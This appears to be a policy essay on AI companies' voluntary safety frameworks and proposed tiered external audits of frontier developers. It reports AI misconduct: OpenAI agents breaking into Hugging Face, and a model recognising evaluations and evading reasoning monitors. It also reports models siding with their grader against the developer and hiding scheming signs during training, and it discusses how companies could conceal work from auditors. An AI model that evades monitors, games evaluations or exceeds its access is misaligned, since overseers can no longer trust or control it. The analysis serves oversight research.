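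In July 2026, the month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two critics told Fortune (2026) that one of the company's internal models seemed to have reached Critical, the level that requires safeguards even during development. In August, OpenAI said for the first time that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, but it was referring to a different model. The critics were judging from outside and may have been wrong. But unlike a LEED applicant, which can't award itself a disputed point, OpenAI decides what its own thresholds mean.

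The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group tracks violations and changes, so its list can't show how often companies keep a promise that puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI appears to have kept such a promise when it paused training for two weeks in August 2026.

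The White House study is more useful for judging how often companies keep their promises, because it assessed every company on the same questions. It found that compliance was weakest on protecting models from theft, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. Some of them may have good security that they sensibly don't describe. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each satisfied two of the three indicators, so a company can evidently publish something about its security without helping thieves.

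### Is there a cluster at the minimum?

The methods that revealed bunching in buildings and refrigerators don't work for AI developers' frameworks. Matisoff and colleagues studied 5,238 buildings whose owners knew the points and thresholds in advance. There are only 12 frameworks, the raters chose their own criteria, and no company was trying to reach 18% on SaferAI's scale. A smooth curve through 12 scores between 8% and 34% wouldn't be evidence for or against bunching.

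Scores do cluster at one value, with at least four of the 16 companies in the White House study getting exactly 11 points out of 30. But reaching 11 points has no particular consequence, and some points took almost no effort. A company with no audio or image models could get seven points without doing much about safety. It got all four points for labelling AI-made content because it had none to label, and it could get one more for belonging to a government consortium and two for describing what its models could do and what people shouldn't use them for.

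A better clue is which promises nearly everybody makes and which nearly everybody avoids:

- All 16 White House signatories reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.
- Nine of the 12 frameworks have reasonably clear rules for deciding whether to release a model. None promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.
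- The three leaders in the institute's index got between B- and B+ for sharing information, but no better than D+ for their plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Part of the reason is probably that a company gives up much less by publishing a document than by letting outsiders criticise its product freely. That can't be the whole reason, since controlling such AI is also an unsolved research problem.

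Laws may soon make a proper test possible by setting a common minimum. California's applies to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). If these developers cut their frameworks back towards what the law requires, they will be treating the legal minimum as enough. If the frameworks stay well above that minimum, there must be another reason, such as customers, staff or conviction.

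### Did voluntary frameworks spread good practice?

Companies argue that voluntary frameworks let them test safety practices that others can copy, and give lawmakers experience on which to base rules. The record supports part of this. The number of frameworks grew from 3 to 12 in less than a year, and GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Singapore similarly decided to make a tested level of its device label compulsory for routers.

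The claim that rules follow evidence has weaker support. Lawmakers adopted the format of the frameworks before anyone had shown that a framework makes a developer's models safer. None of the four ratings shows this either, because none has a comparison group or before-and-after records of harm. Wang and colleagues say it's unclear whether companies did anything for the White House that they wouldn't have done anyway.

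### Are they cheap signals that delay laws?

The first half of the critics' case holds up well for the documents themselves. A careless developer can publish a framework hedged with "may" as easily as a careful one can, so the framework fails Spence's condition for a useful signal. Acting on a framework can be expensive, as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra was, but customers find it much harder to see whether a company has acted than whether it has published a document.

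Critics also expect such promises to erode. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and one reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their promises depend on rivals in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026, which doesn't fit that reviewer's account well. Competition clearly played a part, though. Firstpost reported that Anthropic itself cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

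There is less evidence that the frameworks delayed regulation. Companies have lobbied against binding rules, as the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained in The American Bazaar. OpenAI opposed California's law in 2025. In August 2026 it asked the state to go further, which one expert told Fortune could also hinder its competitors. But lobbying is separate from the frameworks, and no study shows that lawmakers waited because frameworks existed. California, New York and the EU all legislated anyway. The new US administration revoked earlier federal safety requirements in January 2025, but nothing suggests that it did so because companies had their own policies.

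Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) makes a narrower criticism that fits the record better, which is that the voluntary system has started to weaken before governments have set up a lasting alternative. A company that weakens a promise may face no rule in its place, especially in the United States, where the state laws let each developer set its own thresholds.

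## How could a tiered certificate for frontier AI avoid the known failures?

AI developers write their own safety rules and mostly decide for themselves whether they have followed them. A certificate would give that decision to an outside assessor. The most detailed proposal so far bases its tiers on how deeply the assessor investigates. That would help against inflated claims, but it doesn't specify how safe a developer has to be.

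### Four depths of checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. The month it was published, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans to run pilots but doesn't aim to be the industry's auditor.

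| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | One system | Glaring gaps, but not concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas sampled |
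| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | The whole company | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The whole company | Deliberate deception by a determined company |

An auditor at AAL-1 might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of tests that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor at AAL-2 might also report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rule.

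Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they suggest counting a company as leading if any system it produced in the past year was within three months of the best system available at the time.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Since $1 million is only 0.2% of $500 million in revenue, money is unlikely to keep a large developer at AAL-1. Having to let outsiders read its logs and question its staff is probably a greater deterrent, and a careless developer has more to fear from that than a careful one. Spence's condition requires a signal to be harder for the careless developer to send, so a high AAL could be a better signal than a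 published framework.

However, like the Common Criteria levels, AALs grade how rigorous the check is rather than how good the safeguards are. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes, which should make the companies safer but would mean that few bad results are published.

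### What auditors can't do yet

In January 2026 the paper projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. The last two dates depended on large investments beginning soon.

The main obstacle at the upper levels is that an auditor can examine everything the company hands over without learning what it held back. The auditor could also miss someone turning off a safety feature, which takes only moments, or carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

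One partial remedy is to account for the company's computing power. If its chips could have done 1,000 units of work in a month and its verified records explain 970, any secret training run used at most 30 units that month. Such records are still difficult to verify, and the cryptographic tools that could prove what a chip was doing without revealing trade secrets are too slow to use at scale. Brundage and colleagues therefore also suggest rewarding employees who report hidden work.

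### What developers have tried since

Outside evaluators usually test a commercial model by sending questions through the developer's own interface, so the developer could read the questions and train its next model on them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an alternative that Google DeepMind tried in August 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. The test ran inside a sealed computing environment that hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google.

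AVERI ran one test with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) lists the weak points: AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, Google's own services helped verify that the environment was secure, and the model was small enough to fit on one chip. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

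The pilot still improved on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. But the pilot tested a way to keep information secret, not Google's safety practices, which would make up most of an AAL-2 audit.

METR has come closer to a real audit. Brundage and colleagues count its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have announced an AAL-2 audit.

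OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let in embedded assessors, who could get much of the access that AAL-2 requires. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns. Without such terms, a developer could advertise its embedded assessors while the public learns nothing from them.

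### Other schemes on offer

| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses | Who pays | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's system for managing AI | Independent certification bodies | The company | One |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents for business use | Outside auditors | The company | One |
| RAND's security levels | Protection of model weights | No official assessor | No set arrangement | Five |
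| Licensed verifiers | Models or systems, depending on the bill | Private bodies with government approval | Depends on the bill | Usually none |
| Illinois SB 315 (compulsory) | Compliance with the law | An independent auditor | The developer | None |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of the environmental standard ISO 14001. It requires a company to have a system for identifying and managing risks, but sets no maximum level of risk. When the chemical industry added outside audits of companies' management systems to its Responsible Care program, researchers found no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model is safe.

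AIUC-1 comes from the AI Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to want honest audits, unless it cares more about selling policies. The standard is aimed at agents that businesses use, such as customer-service bots, not at the dangers of developing the most advanced models.

RAND's five levels describe which attackers a developer's security should stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. A certificate could combine these levels with AALs, which grade how thoroughly a claim has been checked. A buyer who saw "SL3, checked at AAL-2" would know how strong the protection should be and how much to trust that rating. Developers share no comparable scale for other risks.

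Some bills would license private bodies to certify AI systems. One of them, California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would also have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. Such a shield would also attract the developers with the most to fear from lawsuits, much as TRUSTe's seal attracted sites that needed to look respectable.

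Illinois has gone furthest towards making checks compulsory. From January 2028, developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Cooley (2026). The auditor must be free of specified conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

### Who should choose the level?

Singapore let device makers choose their own certification level, and most chose the lowest. The Pentagon instead ties a contractor's level to the harm a breach could cause. An AI scheme could do the same by requiring AAL-1 for every frontier model and AAL-2 once a model's dangerous abilities reach a set threshold. A leading developer then couldn't settle for AAL-1, but smaller developers could still join at that level.

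This needs capability thresholds that apply to all developers, and someone other than the developer to decide whether a model has reached one.

A voluntary scheme can't force a developer to accept its assigned level, but customers can by refusing to buy without it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits at a specified level before buying AI services, with stricter requirements in health and defence.

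### A minimum for each risk

LEED let owners make up for poor energy scores with points for other things. A single safety score for AI would have the same flaw, with worse consequences. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. Suppose two developers get these marks out of 100:

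| Developer | Misuse | Unintended behaviour | Theft or tampering | Harms from interaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 72.5 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Developer A has the higher average score, but anyone who steals its model can run it without the filters that its other scores depended on. If the certificate required a score of at least 60 for each risk, A would fail and B would pass.

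An audit can find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only employees use. The certificate should therefore cover the whole company or name the systems it leaves out.

### Tightening on schedule and publishing the results

Standards bodies usually take years to revise a standard, while AI systems change in months. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping an audit's goals fixed while letting its methods change. A scheme could also revise its requirements on a set date each year and print the year on the label, so that people can tell a 2027 certificate from a 2029 one.

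It would make more sense to tighten the certificate's requirements as models become more dangerous or attackers more capable than to copy Europe's trigger for rescaling appliance labels, which depends on the share of sales in the top classes. That trigger would work badly with only a dozen or so developers, because two of them could move the share of qualifying companies by 17 percentage points.

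Publishing a rating for each risk would reward developers for exceeding the minimum, which a simple pass doesn't do. Some findings have to stay secret, because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. If developers redact too much, outsiders will know that an audit took place but not what it found.

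If a voluntary scheme publishes failures, some developers will stay out to avoid the risk, as Farhi and colleagues' model predicts. A compulsory audit removes that option.

### Paying assessors and withdrawing certificates

Auditors in Gujarat became far more honest when factories could no longer choose or pay them. AI developers still usually choose and pay their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund assessors. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI itself refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind.

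It is hard for an auditor to stay independent with so few potential clients. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were frontier developers paying equal fees would need at least ten of them to stay within 10%. Only 12 companies in METR's comparison had published frameworks, so one auditor would have to serve nearly the whole industry. Paying auditors from a common fund avoids this, because the auditor no longer depends on any one developer. The fund could also pay a second team to repeat part of each audit, as the fund in Gujarat did.

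Brundage and colleagues want AI certificates, unlike LEED plaques, to lapse or drop a level automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger this. Withdrawal also has to harm the developer, for example through lost government contracts or insurance.

### Models that change and models that notice tests

A developer can alter how a model behaves without changing the model itself, by changing its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. An annual audit can't keep up with these changes or with new releases, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the system they test is the one customers get, and some automated monitoring would continue between the larger reviews.

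Tests also become less informative when a model recognises them. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi quotes, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks and unrecognised tests, but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises nine tests in ten. An assessor would measure a rate of 0.19%, about a fifth of the rate in ordinary tasks.

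The double-blind pilot hid the test questions from Google, but the model still had to read them and might have recognized them as a test. Records of what a model did in real use are better evidence of how it behaves, and auditors would see much more of them at AAL-3 than at AAL-1.

Apollo Research wants outside assessors to examine training as well. It argues that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and then hide them by the end. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, Apollo found that an early version of an OpenAI model sided with the system grading it, against its developer's preferences, 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. An assessor who saw only one version would have missed the trend. But developers guard their training data and methods closely, so this may be the hardest access to get.

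### Few assessors, and developers who control the door

Many people who know enough to audit a frontier developer have worked for one or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings. They also propose graded accreditation for auditors and extra training for academics. Even a good supply of auditors won't be enough without good tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

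Assessors also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this. One described being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out.

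The public record doesn't settle who is right. Either way, AAL-2 relies on interviewing employees, who will probably say less if they aren't sure what they may tell an assessor. An audit contract could reduce this problem by listing what staff may disclose and protecting those who stay within the list. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. Under that rule, METR might have had to count the excluded training run against OpenAI in its report on the Hugging Face incident, unless OpenAI could justify the exclusion.

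### False comfort, large firms and missing laws

Critics worry that certificates will reassure people more than they should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

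Brundage and colleagues answer that each AAL comes with a list of what it can't detect, and that every report should state its scope and exclusions. That should work for an insurer or government buyer with experts who read the report, but it will do less for someone who sees "Level 2" in an advertisement and takes it as a safety rating.

Certification could also entrench large firms. An AAL-1 audit would cost a start-up with $5 million in revenue 6% to 12% of that revenue. Proponents can reply that the audits are meant only for frontier developers, and the Illinois requirement exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. This reply is weaker for developers that let anyone download their models. Brundage and colleagues designed their proposal mainly for models that stay under the developer's control, and a scheme that gives credit for filters and monitoring would favour those models.

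The remaining objection is that lawmakers may accept certificates in place of rules. Brundage and colleagues say that audits should complement regulation, and that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against. Existing laws contain few such standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes the audit in Illinois's law as relatively modest, because it checks whether a developer follows its own published framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. The center still supports the law and expects it to help build auditing expertise, but says the audits will serve their purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks.

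A developer can pass such an audit more easily if it promises less. Google DeepMind and xAI had made their frameworks vaguer before Illinois passed its law. Comparing other developers' current frameworks with the versions in force when audits begin in 2028 would show whether they are doing the same.
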